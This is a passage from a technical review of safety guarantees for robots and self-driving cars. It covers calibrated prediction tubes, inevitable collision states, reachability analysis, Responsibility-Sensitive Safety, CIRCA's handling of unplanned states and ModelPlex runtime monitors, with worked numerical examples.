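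Nath and colleagues use conformal prediction to calculate how far the real latent state could be from the predicted one. Their planner adds up these possible errors step by step to form a tube, a range of latent states around the planned path. It accepts a plan only if the whole tube avoids states that another network classifies as unsafe. To keep the chance of leaving the tube below 5 percent over 10 steps, it allows a 0.5 percent chance at each step. This requires at least 199 prediction errors in the calibration set, because with fewer the method gives an infinitely wide margin.

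In three simulated tasks with 35 starting positions each, the planner respected the safety limit in 100 percent of runs when moving a two-joint arm, 94 percent when carrying a cube and 100 percent when moving a rope around an obstacle. A filter based on Nakamura and colleagues' method achieved 100, 0 and 37 percent on the same tasks. The theorem covers only the latent states, and the network that classifies them as safe or unsafe can misclassify them.

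Kim and colleagues translate the model's predictions back into physical positions, so they can check distances to obstacles directly. Their JEPA-Shield system parks simulated cars and lorries with trailers. It accepts the start of a manoeuvre only if the vehicle could then stop safely, even with the largest prediction errors that the calibration allows for. In the trailer task, 34 percent of runs were unsafe without the safety check, and none were unsafe with it. JEPA-Shield caused no violations in its 288 trials across three parking tasks.

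Its theorem assumes that obstacles stay still, and it covers the vehicle's position only at the end of each short block of actions. It also assumes that errors for the chosen plan resemble those in the calibration data. This is hard to meet for the reason You and colleagues give: a planner picks the plan that looks best, and a plan may look best because the model is wrong about it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold simultaneously for all the plans the planner examines, so the chosen plan has to meet the assumption separately.

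### Three meanings of "guarantee"

Researchers use "guarantee" for three different claims. CIRCA's proofs cover every case that the model allows, however rare. If the model matches the real world, the proofs can establish an interval of predictive sufficiency, because they rule out every course of events in which the condition ends too soon.

A calibrated method gives a probability instead, for cases like those in its calibration data. Suppose it gives a probability of at least 95 percent that a part will stay on the belt for the next 4 seconds. An arm that relied on this 1,000 times a day could reach for a missing part 50 of those times on average. As with the vehicle that had a 96 percent chance of crossing safely, the 4 seconds are not an interval of predictive sufficiency.

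They could still serve as a probabilistic version of one if the stated probability covered the whole period at once, as the probability for Nath and colleagues' tube covers every step of a plan. The period would also have to include planning time. Nath and colleagues' planner took between 0.36 and 0.65 seconds per step on average, and a real part would keep moving along the belt while the planner worked. The designer would also have to establish an upper limit on planning time, because some steps could take longer than the average.

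The third claim is that a robot succeeded in trials. Trials test the whole system, including errors nobody thought to model, but only under the conditions of those trials. Even under those conditions, JEPA-Shield's record of 288 trials without a violation is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true failure rate of about 1 percent. Success rates also can't give an interval, because they don't show how long any condition will last.

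A designer could combine a learned model with a calculated delay. On the conveyor, a network could find the parts in the camera image, while the designer would still calculate the minimum delay from the spacing of the parts and the speed of the belt. The 10-second limit would then apply to every part, and the calibration data would be needed only to estimate how often the network misses one.

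## States from which no safe action remains

The planners and filters described so far can keep a robot safe only while it still has a safe action. A planner may fail to find one because it ran out of time, because its model contains no safe plan, or because the robot is in an unrecoverable state, where it will fail whatever it does.

### Three reasons for finding no plan

*Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi et al., 2022) describes a planner for self-driving cars that starts from a rough path and adjusts it until it stays on the road and clear of other traffic. The planner may not find a solution in the time allowed, and the outcome depends on the starting path. If it fails, a safe path may still exist, so it makes sense to try again from a better starting path. Hawasly and colleagues find a better starting path by first solving a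 simplified version of the problem. Because this takes extra time, they also trained a neural network to suggest a starting path quickly.

In an emergency, a planner may not have time for a second attempt. *Dodging the Moose* (2026) reports tests in which an electric car had to avoid a stationary obstacle that appeared suddenly. Planners often save time by starting from their previous solution, but that solution predates the obstacle and may be far from any path around it. The car has to use the best workable path its planner has found when time runs out.

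More time doesn't help if the model contains no safe plan. *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* (Vermaelen and Holvoet, 2023) uses a planner that always finds a safe plan if its model contains one. In the paper's example, a robot moves on a five-by-five grid where the cells along the edge are unsafe, perhaps because they lie next to stairs. Each move takes the robot one cell up, down, left or right, but the robot may also drift one cell sideways. From a corner of the inner three-by-three area, any of the four moves could end on the edge.

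The planner must find an action for every cell, so it reports that no complete plan exists and returns the problem cells to the developer. The developer could build a robot that drifts less or put a railing along the stairs. The developer could also assume that the robot never enters those corners, but would have to justify this, because a move to the right from the centre of the grid can end in one.

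LaValle's textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* describes a vehicle that has no safe action available because it is travelling at 100 kilometres per hour, 2 metres from a large wall. To stop in time, it would have to brake at 193 metres per second squared, about twenty times the acceleration of gravity. Neither a longer search nor a better model can prevent this crash, so the only useful response is to reduce the harm. For example, a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 48 metres to stop from that speed. If it starts braking 30 metres from the wall, it will hit the wall at 61 kilometres per hour instead of 100.

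A planner's failure to find a safe plan is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Even an exhaustive search can miss a safe plan, as CIRCA's does when it combines worst cases that can't occur together, and the model may contain dangers that don't exist. To prove that a state is unrecoverable, an engineer needs a model that includes every action the robot can take and no impossible dangers. The laws of motion provide such a model for the vehicle at the wall, but few situations are as clear.

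### Inevitable collision states

Fraichard and Asama (2003) formally defined the unrecoverable states of moving robots in *Inevitable Collision States. A Step Towards Safer Robots?* A state s is an inevitable collision state if every sequence of controls the robot could apply from s eventually leads to a collision. The time of the collision can differ between sequences. For example, braking might only delay a collision that would happen sooner if the robot accelerated.

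Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, derived three requirements for avoiding such states. The robot must consider its own dynamics, how other objects will move, and a long enough period into the future.

The first requirement follows from the distance a robot needs to stop. If it travels at speed v, reacts after a delay τ and then brakes at a rate a, this distance is:

D = vτ + v²/2a

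Suppose the robot is moving at 2 metres per second, takes 0.5 seconds to react, and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It travels 1 metre before it starts to brake and 2 metres while braking, so it needs 3 metres to stop. If it detects an obstacle 2.5 metres ahead and can't steer around it, it is already in an inevitable collision state, even though it hasn't touched anything yet.

The same formula gives a speed limit. If the robot's sensors reach a distance R, D must be no greater than R, which means that:

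v ≤ −aτ + √(a²τ² + 2aR)

For a range of 4 metres, the speed limit is −0.5 + √8.25, or about 2.37 metres per second. Rounding this up to 2.4 would be unsafe, because the robot would need 4.08 metres to stop. The delay τ must include the longest wait between sensor readings, just as CIRCA's preemption rule includes the period of each test. On a wet floor where the robot can brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared, the limit falls to 1.77 metres per second.

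All this assumes that the obstacle stands still. If it instead approaches at 1 metre per second along a narrow corridor, stopping is not enough. The robot has to stop and then reverse until it is moving away at 1 metre per second. A robot travelling at 2 metres per second needs a gap of (2 + 1)²/2 = 4.5 metres when it starts to brake, plus 1.5 metres for the delay, or 6 metres in total.

A planner that doesn't look far enough ahead can miss such a collision. If the gap is 4.4 metres when the robot starts to brake, the obstacle will catch it after about 2.55 seconds, even if the robot brakes and reverses as hard as it can. A planner that checks only the next 2 seconds finds no collision and accepts the state. Fraichard therefore requires an infinite time horizon in general. A finite horizon is enough if the robot will reach a goal where it is certain to be safe, or if nothing else moves, since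 the planner then only needs to check the period until the robot can stop.

Several robots that had worked among the public failed these requirements. Rackham, a museum guide in Toulouse, treated moving people as if they were standing still. The museum guides Minerva, Rhino and Robox did the same, but they did check that they could stop before hitting anything. MAid, an automated wheelchair tested in the railway station at Ulm, predicted the motion of people around it but ignored any collision more than a fixed time ahead. None of these robots had noticeable problems with collisions. Fraichard conjectured that this was because people avoided them. The robots might have collided with people who couldn't see them, so their good record is weak evidence that their methods were safe.

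### Working backwards from failure

The viability kernel is the set of all states from which a robot can avoid failure forever. All other states are unrecoverable. A safely-controlled set in CIRCA lies inside the viability kernel of CIRCA's model, but is usually smaller because it contains only the states that one plan can lead to.

A computer can find the kernel by working backwards from failure. Suppose a robot drives along a row of squares towards a wall at a speed of 0, 1, 2 or 3 squares per step. At each step, it can keep its speed or change it by one, and it then moves as many squares as its new speed. The computer first marks every state in which all choices lead to an immediate crash. These are speed 2 with no free squares ahead and speed 3 with at most one. It then marks any state whose choices all lead to a crash or to a marked state. This adds speed 3 with two free squares, because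 the robot can avoid an immediate crash only by slowing to speed 2, which leaves it at speed 2 with no free squares, a state already marked. Another round marks no new states, so the unmarked states are the kernel.

This method is called backward reachability. Many versions calculate a safety margin for each state instead of just marking it. They use the formula that the latent safety filters described earlier approximate, which *CrossSafe* (2026) gives in its basic form:

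V(s) = min{ h(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

Here h(s) is the present margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and f(s, a) is the state that follows from action a. V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it always chooses the best action, so failure is unavoidable if V(s) is negative. To allow for gusts of wind or an opponent, the calculation uses the worst disturbance d after each action, which changes the second term to maxₐ min_d V(f(s, a, d)). A negative V then means that no action can guarantee safety, although the robot may still survive if the actual disturbances are milder.

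The difficulty is the number of states. A grid with 51 values per quantity has about 130,000 cells for three quantities, 6.8 million for four and 17.6 billion for six. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) puts the practical limit of such grids at fewer than six quantities in most cases. A six-joint arm has twelve, because each joint has an angle and a speed.

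For small problems, the calculation used to take minutes or hours, so engineers did it in advance. But a stored result becomes wrong if conditions change, for example if the floor gets wet. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, November 2026) reports a program fast enough to repeat the calculation while a robot is moving. On a workstation graphics processor, the program solved a standard three-quantity problem, in which one vehicle evades another, in 8.9 milliseconds, or 112 times a second. A four-quantity version took 16 milliseconds with 31 values per quantity, but 222 milliseconds with 51. On a smaller computer designed for robots, the program could still repeat the 31-value version 19 times a second.

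If a moving robot had to wait those 222 milliseconds for the result before braking, its delay would rise from 0.5 to 0.72 seconds, and its highest safe speed with a 4-metre sensor range would fall from 2.37 to about 2.2 metres per second. The coarse grid is faster but blurs the boundary between safe and unsafe states. Reduced numerical precision can also put states near the boundary on the wrong side, so Weekly and Bayen advise treating a thin band there as uncertain. They have not yet tested their program as a safety filter under changing conditions. Their main demonstration was a simulation that assigned six drones to wildfires in shifting wind.

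Neural networks can handle far more quantities because they don't store a value for every cell. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) trained networks on problems with up to 80 quantities. Training starts at the end of the period and works backwards in short stages, each building on the finished result of the one before. In the 80-quantity problem, for which the exact answer is known, the network wrongly classified 2.1 percent of the unsafe states as safe.

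In another test, a simulated quadrotor had to pass through a gate while staying within speed limits. The learned controller succeeded from only 4.8 percent of random starting states, mainly because gravity made failure unavoidable from most of them. Two other planning methods succeeded from just 0.3 and 2.1 percent, so they must have failed from many states in which the quadrotor could still have been saved. Feng and colleagues verified nearly all of the region that their network classified as safe, but only statistically. They have very high confidence that at most 1 percent of the states in the verified region lead to failure.

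Feng and colleagues also used their method on a small physical racing car. A controller that only followed the racing line caused three collisions in its first lap. With the safety filter, the car completed ten laps without a collision at speeds of up to 1.5 metres per second. Computing and communication added a delay of about 50 milliseconds, which they did not model directly. They had trained the filter to withstand disturbances and relied on that training to handle the delay as well.

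### When others can move in any way

Faster computation doesn't help if the model places no limit on where people might go. Suppose someone 10 metres from the robot can move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction. After 1 second, that person could be anywhere within a circle of radius 2 metres, and after 5 seconds the circle reaches the robot's present position. The circle eventually covers the whole building, including every path the robot could take, so every state counts as an inevitable collision state, even standing still.

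*Motion Safety with People* (Fraichard, 2015) concludes that nobody can guarantee the complete absence of collisions around people. Using probabilities to give more weight to the paths people are most likely to take only reduces the risk. However, *Relaxing the Inevitable Collision State Concept to Address Provably Safe Mobile Robot* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2011) cites a proof that a robot can always escape if it is fast enough compared with everything else, but notes that such conditions rarely hold in practice. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* also reports two special cases in which a robot could stay safe indefinitely among moving objects.

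In the general case, a designer must either promise less or assume more about other people.

### Being at rest before a collision

Fraichard's own proposal is a weaker guarantee called passive safety, under which a robot may be involved in a collision but must have stopped before it happens. Bouraine and colleagues accordingly define a braking inevitable collision state as one from which the robot cannot stop before a collision, whatever it does. To check a state, the robot looks for a braking manoeuvre that stays clear of every growing circle until it has stopped. It needs to look only as far ahead as its braking time, and it can end the search once it finds one such manoeuvre.

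Bouraine and colleagues designed the method for robots that can't see everything around them. The method treats every point on the edge of the visible area as a person who might start moving towards the robot. The robot can ignore everything beyond the edge, because anyone coming from there has to cross it first. The ring of sensors around the building in the earlier demolition example worked for the same reason.

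Passive safety lowers the speed limit. If other people can move at up to w metres per second, they can cover w(τ + v/a) metres while the robot reacts and stops, so the robot needs:

vτ + v²/2a + w(τ + v/a) ≤ R

If people can move at up to 2 metres per second, the highest safe speed with the same 4-metre range, delay and brakes is 1 metre per second, less than half the limit for stationary obstacles. If someone stands within 1 metre, the robot can't move at all, because that person could reach it during the half-second delay. In a crowd, it might never get anywhere.

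A more serious objection is that a stopped robot can be dangerous. Bouraine and colleagues define a robot at rest as safe even if something is hitting it. A car that stopped in the fast lane of a motorway and was then hit by a lorry would meet this definition. The guarantee is also useless to an aeroplane, which can't stop in the air, although it may be able to circle. Bouraine and colleagues reply that a limited guarantee is better than none, and that there would be no collisions if everything around the robot followed the same rule. Fraichard adds that people also try to avoid collisions. This makes passive safety more attractive in a museum than on a motorway, where other drivers may not be able to avoid a stopped car.

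### Assuming that others behave reasonably

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) assume more about how other drivers will behave. They point out that a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot ensure that none of them hits it, and that it could avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. They instead propose Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which is meant to guarantee that a self-driving car will never cause an accident. It is based on the legal duty of care, under which a driver must allow for reasonable mistakes by others but not for everything they could physically do.

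They turn five common-sense rules into mathematics. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly, must not insist on its right of way, must be careful where it can't see well, and must avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another. For the first rule, the rear car must keep at least this distance:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/2b − v₂²/2B

Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at rate a during that time and then brakes at only rate b, while the front car brakes at rate B. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. For a stationary obstacle and no acceleration, the formula gives the stopping distance used above.

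Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is 40.4 metres. If the gap becomes smaller than this, the rear car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 metres per second squared or more until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car brakes no harder than B and doesn't reverse.

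The rules also avoid the huge grids used in backward reachability. The car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each nearby vehicle and obeys the strictest one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had to choose the rules carefully so that these requirements would not conflict. If a car also had to speed up whenever another vehicle approached from behind, it could have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

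The guarantee depends on the assumed values. If the front car in the example can brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the rear car needs 45.4 metres, so a gap of 40.4 metres is 5 metres too short. Assuming a higher value of B covers more cases but makes the car drive more timidly. In the extreme case, it treats every vehicle ahead as stationary and keeps 65.4 metres away. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these values, which would make the acceptable level of risk a public decision, although the values might still not hold for every driver.

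*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, states that the safety proofs assume other vehicles act responsibly. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to expect all drivers to always follow the rules exactly, but still uses the rules to determine who is responsible for an accident. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety guarantees that there will be no collision at all, but only if others are not careless. Passive safety holds even if they are, because it needs only a limit on how fast they can move.

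A passenger may also care less about who caused a crash than about surviving it. The fifth rule partly answers this objection by requiring the car to avoid accidents that would be someone else's fault if it can do so safely. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) defends the narrower promise, arguing that no car can avoid every situation in which others could hit it. It mentions a related method that calculates where other vehicles could go, excluding any behaviour for which they alone would be to blame.

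Researchers were still extending the rules in 2026, for example in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*. Assumptions about a car's own abilities can be as hard to justify as those about other drivers. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that allowing for the worst variations in vehicles, roads and weather can severely restrict what a car may do, and that in some situations no guarantee is possible. Suppose the rear car in the example above might be on a patch of ice, where it can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, while the car in front is on dry road. The safe distance rises from 40 to 206 metres. A car that can't rule out ice would have to leave that gap everywhere, and on a busy road other drivers would keep moving into it.

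## Noticing during operation that the plan no longer fits

A guarantee can stop applying while a robot is working, for example when a car drives onto ice that its model doesn't include. *Detecting and Reacting to Unplanned-for World States* (Atkins, Durfee and Shin, 1996) assumes that a robot will detect such unexpected situations only if looking for them is one of its tasks, because it has limited sensors and computing time and uses them for its tasks.

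In CIRCA, the real-time subsystem runs only the tests in its timetable. If none of them checks the position of the landing gear, the subsystem can start to land an aircraft without detecting that the gear has retracted. Atkins and colleagues therefore extended the planner to build and schedule tests for situations that its plan can't handle.

### States the plan does not handle

A plan handles a state if it keeps the robot safe there and can still reach the goal. Atkins and colleagues describe several classes of state that a plan doesn't handle:

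- A dead-end state is safe, but the plan contains no path from it to the goal.
- A removed state is one that the planner knew about but dropped as improbable, because the Scheduler couldn't fit in all the reactions.
- An imminent-failure state is one that the planner considers unreachable, and from which a single known change leads to failure.
- An unmodelled state differs from the others in a feature that the model doesn't contain.

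Dead ends arise because CIRCA's planner needs only one path to the goal. A state is a dead end "by necessity" if no available action could lead to the goal, and "by choice" if such actions exist but the planner selected none of them.

Removing states from a plan weakens its original guarantee. The planner in *Plan Development using Local Probabilistic Models* (Atkins, Durfee and Shin, 1996) gives each outside change a probability that depends on how long the change has been possible. If the Scheduler cannot produce a schedule, the planner drops the least probable changes, the states that follow from them, and the reactions those states would need. The paper's example is an aircraft flying into a tornado, where the effects would be hard even to list because the aircraft could lose any of its parts and end up at any angle and altitude.

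If a robot reaches an imminent-failure state, either the model is wrong or the planner excluded that possibility, so a state can be both removed and imminent-failure. The method can't detect unmodelled states. For example, if the model has no feature for ice on the wings, the planner can't represent an iced-up aircraft or build a test for one.

Some modelled states fit none of these classes, and CIRCA has no test for them either. In a later version of *Detecting and Reacting to Unplanned-for World States* (1997), Atkins, Durfee and Shin consider what could happen to a robot in such a state. It may return to a state that the plan handles, or move to an imminent-failure state, where a test will detect the problem. It may also stay safe forever without reaching its goal.

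### Building the tests

The planner makes its normal plan, then lists the states in each class that it can test for. To find dead ends, it follows every path from each reachable state and keeps the states with no path to the goal. To find removed states, it restores the improbable changes and works out which new states could follow while the robot follows its plan. To find imminent-failure states, it takes each change that leads directly to failure, lists every state in which that change could happen, and deletes those it has already classed as reachable.

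Checking every feature of every listed state would take too long, so the planner passes the lists to ID3, a program that builds decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a classification. ID3 takes the unhandled states as positive examples and reachable states as negative ones, and searches for a small set of questions that separates them. Dead ends are themselves reachable, so for them the negative examples are the reachable states that lead to the goal.

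If the landing gear is down in every reachable state and up in every imminent-failure state, the aircraft only has to check the gear, not its altitude, heading or location. But the tree is guaranteed to classify correctly only the states on the two lists. It may classify any other state either way, which may cause a false alarm or a missed one.

The list of imminent-failure states can also be very long. If a dangerous change depends on only 2 of 30 yes-or-no features, the other 28 can take any values, which gives about 268 million states. In the 1997 version, Atkins and colleagues hoped to use a random sample of these states instead, and to stop building the tree when time ran out. They accepted that the resulting test would "not be 100% accurate".

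### Planning again from an unexpected state

When one of these tests detects an unhandled state, the real-time subsystem reads the values of all the features one after another and sends them to the planner. Atkins and colleagues assume that no value changes before the last reading. In Musliner and Durfee's terms, each reading needs an interval of predictive sufficiency that lasts until the report is complete.

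The robot continues with its old plan while the planner works, so it may be in a different state by the time the new plan is ready. The planner starts from the reported state, works out every state that the robot could reach in the meantime through outside changes or the old plan's actions, and treats these as possible starting states for the new plan. It also chooses a new short-term goal that the robot can pursue from the reported state, such as flying around the airfield to attempt another landing. The method assumes that the model contains no further relevant errors.

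The new plan must also be ready in time to prevent the failure. CIRCA's planner could originally take as long as it needed, because the running plan kept the robot safe indefinitely. The running plan no longer provides that protection in a removed or imminent-failure state. Suppose an aircraft will touch down 60 seconds after its gear retracts. If up to 5 seconds can pass before a test detects the problem, and climbing away takes up to 10, the planner and Scheduler have at most 45 seconds.

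Atkins and colleagues' planner had no upper limit on its planning time, so they couldn't prove that a new plan would meet such a deadline. They admitted the reaction was only "coincidentally real-time", the same fault Musliner and Durfee found in reactive systems. For their trials, they assumed the aircraft was high enough and far enough from the runway to leave time for replanning. They suggested that a later version could limit planning time or prepare some reactions in advance.

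### The landing-gear trials

The trials used a simulated F-16 that took off, flew a circuit around an airfield and landed. In each of seven runs, the landing gear unexpectedly retracted just after the aircraft began its final approach. Atkins and colleagues varied the model's contents and left out the detection tests in the first two runs.

| Run | Retraction in the model? | Lowering the gear in the model? | State detected | Result |
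|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Not applicable | None (no tests) | Landed with gear up and crashed |
| 2 | Yes | Not applicable | None (no tests) | Flew straight on, ran out of fuel and crashed |
| 3 | Yes | No | Dead end by necessity | Circled, ran out of fuel and crashed |
| 4 | Yes | No | Dead end by necessity | Gear came down by itself; landed safely |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Dead end by choice | Lowered gear on a second circuit; landed safely |
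| 6 | Yes, as improbable | Yes, but slow | Removed | Lowered gear on a second circuit; landed safely |
| 7 | No | Yes | Imminent failure | Lowered gear on a second circuit; landed safely |

Both runs without detection ended in a crash, compared with one of the five runs with it. Runs 3 and 4 had the same set-up, and their outcomes differed only by chance. Detection gave the aircraft more time, but the aircraft's model included no way to lower the landing gear.

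In run 2, the plan avoided a gear-up landing by holding altitude. The planner classified this as safe, although the aircraft would eventually run out of fuel. Atkins and colleagues do not mention fuel among their model's features. A state that is safe in the model can therefore be dangerous if the robot stays there too long.

Run 6 shows why it can be worth watching for a danger even when the robot has no time to prepare for it. Lowering the gear took too long to schedule alongside the other landing tasks, but a test of the gear's position did fit. The robot could then leave lowering the gear out of its plan until it was needed.

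These runs show that the method can work for each class it covers, but not how often it would work, because Atkins and colleagues created each situation on purpose and the fault appeared in a single feature. They report similar results for a second emergency, with another aircraft on a collision course.

### Checking every step against the model

CIRCA's tests check for states that the planner has listed. A run-time monitor built with ModelPlex instead checks whether the model allows each change that the sensors record. It can therefore detect a problem that nobody has listed, as long as the problem affects something the monitor measures.

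Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, explain the method with a water tank that must not overflow. A controller measures the water level and sets the flow into or out of the tank. Let x be the last measured level, f the chosen flow, and x⁺ the level measured t seconds later. The tank holds m litres, and at most ε seconds pass between measurements. The model allows the step from x to x⁺ if all of these conditions hold:

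−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

x⁺ = x + ft

x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε

Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, the controller measures the level at least every 2 seconds, and the last measurement was 9 litres. The first condition limits the inflow to 0.5 litres per second. If the controller chooses 0.4, the level should be 9.8 litres after 2 seconds. If it is 9.9 instead, the monitor raises an alarm even though the tank has not overflowed, because an alarm raised only at overflow would come too late to prevent it.

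Mitsch and Platzer derive these conditions by proof, starting from the statement that some run of the verified model leads from the previous measurement to the new one. This statement is hard to check on a working machine because the model contains a loop and a differential equation. A theorem-proving program therefore turns the statement into simple arithmetic by reducing the loop to a single round and replacing the differential equation with its solution, x + ft. The program also proves that the resulting conditions imply the original statement, so the model allows any step that passes them.

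If the system starts in a safe state and every step passes, the safety proof covers each state measured so far. Writing the pass conditions by hand would be risky. For example, the model resets its clock t to zero at the start of each step, and someone might wrongly conclude that t must still be zero at the end.

According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), such monitors check that the system complies with the whole model and that the controls are safe, so they can detect a faulty pipe as well as a faulty controller. But the check on the water level works only after the water has moved, so Mitsch and Platzer add two checks that run before the controller's decision takes effect.

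A controller monitor checks the controller's decision. With 9 litres in the tank, it would reject an inflow of 0.8 litres per second. A prediction monitor also allows for a limited difference between the model and reality. If the real flow can differ from the chosen one by up to 0.1 litres per second, an inflow of 0.5 could raise the level to 10.2 litres before the next measurement, so the monitor rejects it. It accepts 0.4, which gives at most 10 litres. If a burst pipe could add any amount of water between measurements, no monitor could guarantee that the tank won't overflow.

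When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot switches to a safe fallback action. This works only if the robot is still in a state from which the fallback can prevent failure.

### What sensor error does to the check

The condition x⁺ = x + ft requires exact equality, so with a real sensor the monitor would raise false alarms almost constantly. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) handles readings that may be wrong by up to a known amount Δ. Its monitor accepts two readings if the model allows the system to move from some true value within Δ of the first to some true value within Δ of the second.

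If Δ is 0.1 litres, a reading of 9 means the true level is between 8.9 and 9.1. Adding 0.8 litres gives a level between 9.7 and 9.9, so the next reading could be anything from 9.6 to 10. The monitor therefore accepts a difference of up to 2Δ, or 0.2 litres, from the expected reading. The reading of 9.9 that set off an alarm before would now pass. The controller must also plan for the highest possible level, 9.1 litres, which lowers the highest safe inflow from 0.5 to 0.45 litres per second.

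A monitor that compares only the last two readings can miss a slow change. Suppose all the valves are closed but water is leaking in, and the readings are 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 litres. Each step is only 0.1 litres, so the monitor accepts every reading. Over n steps, the true level could move 2Δ(n + 1) away from the model's prediction, which is 2.2 litres after ten steps when Δ is 0.1 litres. The controller can still prevent an overflow if it leaves enough margin for sensor error at each new reading, but the monitor gives no early warning that the model is wrong.

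Mitsch and Platzer solve this by carrying forward the range of possible true values. In the example, the first reading puts the level between 4.9 and 5.1 litres. The second puts it between 5.0 and 5.2. Because the level is constant in the model, only 5.0 to 5.1 remains possible. The third reading leaves only 5.1. The fourth puts the level at 5.2 or higher, so no constant level fits all the readings and the monitor raises an alarm.

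This method assumes that the sensor's readings always stay within its stated error. If the sensor stuck at 5.0 while the valves were closed, its readings would match the model however much water leaked in.

### Monitoring a learned world model

ModelPlex needs a model that rules some steps out. A learned world model usually gives only predictions, so a monitor measures how far they were from what then happened. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), the model continually predicts the next n states. The monitor later calculates the average error for each sensor value:

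e = (1/n) Σᵢ |x̂ᵢ − xᵢ|

Here x̂ᵢ is the value predicted i steps ahead and xᵢ is the value the robot recorded. Once the model is fully trained, this error stays roughly constant in normal operation, so the monitor raises an alarm when the error passes a fixed threshold. The monitor also checks predictions of the reward, a score for how well the robot is doing its task, because an error in predicting the sensor values doesn't show whether a change affects the task.

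The method assumes that the robot's controller is unreliable wherever the model predicts badly, because both learned from the same data. It also takes time, since the error of a ten-step prediction isn't known until ten steps later, and averaging one large error with nine small ones can hide it.

*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) surveys several other monitors of this kind. Check-VLA compares the robot's chosen actions with the predictions of a separate world model that stays fixed during the check. When to Trust Imagination lets the robot follow its plan until the predicted future diverges from reality, then makes it replan. World Model Failure Classification uses conformal prediction to set thresholds that separate success, known kinds of failure and unfamiliar situations. A monitor that only compares predictions with observations can't detect something missing from both,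 like the red cars in the earlier example.

### Checking the conditions behind a guarantee

A guarantee can become invalid before any prediction turns out wrong. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposes self-certification, in which a robot monitors whether it is still within the limits for which a regulator certified it. The robot would have a safety model containing the assumptions behind its certification, and a self model describing how each of its components should behave.

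For example, the self model may specify that a sensor provides 20 readings per second. If the rate drops to 10, the robot can conclude that the sensor is faulty, even if every reading is correct. A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second would then cover 2 metres between readings instead of 1, so a stopping distance based on the old rate would be too short. A sensor that sends wrong readings on time is harder to detect.

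Fisher and colleagues also describe a drone that must report its status to its operator at least once a second. Its self model defines the antenna as working if it can both send and receive. When the antenna is damaged, the monitor infers that the drone can't send and raises an alarm, but the drone may have lost only the ability to receive. To allow for this, the drone's decision-making program assesses the fault before choosing a response, such as an emergency landing.

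The initial plan was to write the monitors by hand, because the documents that justify a certification are long and informal. If those documents leave out an assumption, the robot won't monitor it.

*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) proposes similar checks for robots with learned world models. Before acting, the robot would check whether its observations are fresh enough, whether the model applies to the present situation, whether the evidence supports the model's limits on risk, and whether a backup action is still feasible. In the paper's main example, a car turns left across a road where something may be hiding a pedestrian. If the evidence isn't sufficient, the car could wait or creep forward to get a better view.

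The freshness check is the closest to predictive sufficiency. A designer could define a reading as fresh if its interval of predictive sufficiency lasts until the action is complete. Ma and colleagues write that the evidence needed depends on the action, how far ahead the robot must look, and where it is operating, but they don't explain how to calculate it and report no experiments. They also note that adjusting a model's probabilities can't reveal a hazard that the model has no way to represent. The same limit applies to Atkins and colleagues' unmodelled states.

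### False alarms, missed alarms and the cost of checking

A stricter monitor misses fewer problems but raises more false alarms. Ma and colleagues suggest measuring both "unsafe acceptance" and "unnecessary deferral", since a robot that always waits would never accept an unsafe action.

Even a very low rate of false alarms per check can be a problem, because monitors run so often. Suppose a monitor checks ten times a second and wrongly rejects one normal step in 10,000. It will raise 3.6 false alarms an hour. If a real problem occurs once every 1,000 hours, the monitor will raise 3,600 false alarms for each real problem. An operator would probably start ignoring the alarms, and a car that stopped each time would be dangerous on a motorway.

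In their 2018 simulations, Mitsch and Platzer measured how often their monitors wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected a step. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With sensor error, 94 percent of the steps that the water-tank monitor accepted complied with the model, and it accepted 93 percent of the steps that complied. The corresponding figures for a train controller were 100 and 98 percent. Wrongly accepting a step doesn't necessarily lead to an overflow, because the controller can leave a margin for errors of this size.

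Designers can also choose which kind of error a monitor makes. Computers round numbers, so a level slightly above the limit might appear exactly at the limit. Mitsch and Platzer avoid this by calculating with a small range certain to contain the true value and accepting a step only if the whole range passes. Rounding can then cause an unnecessary alarm but can't hide a violation.

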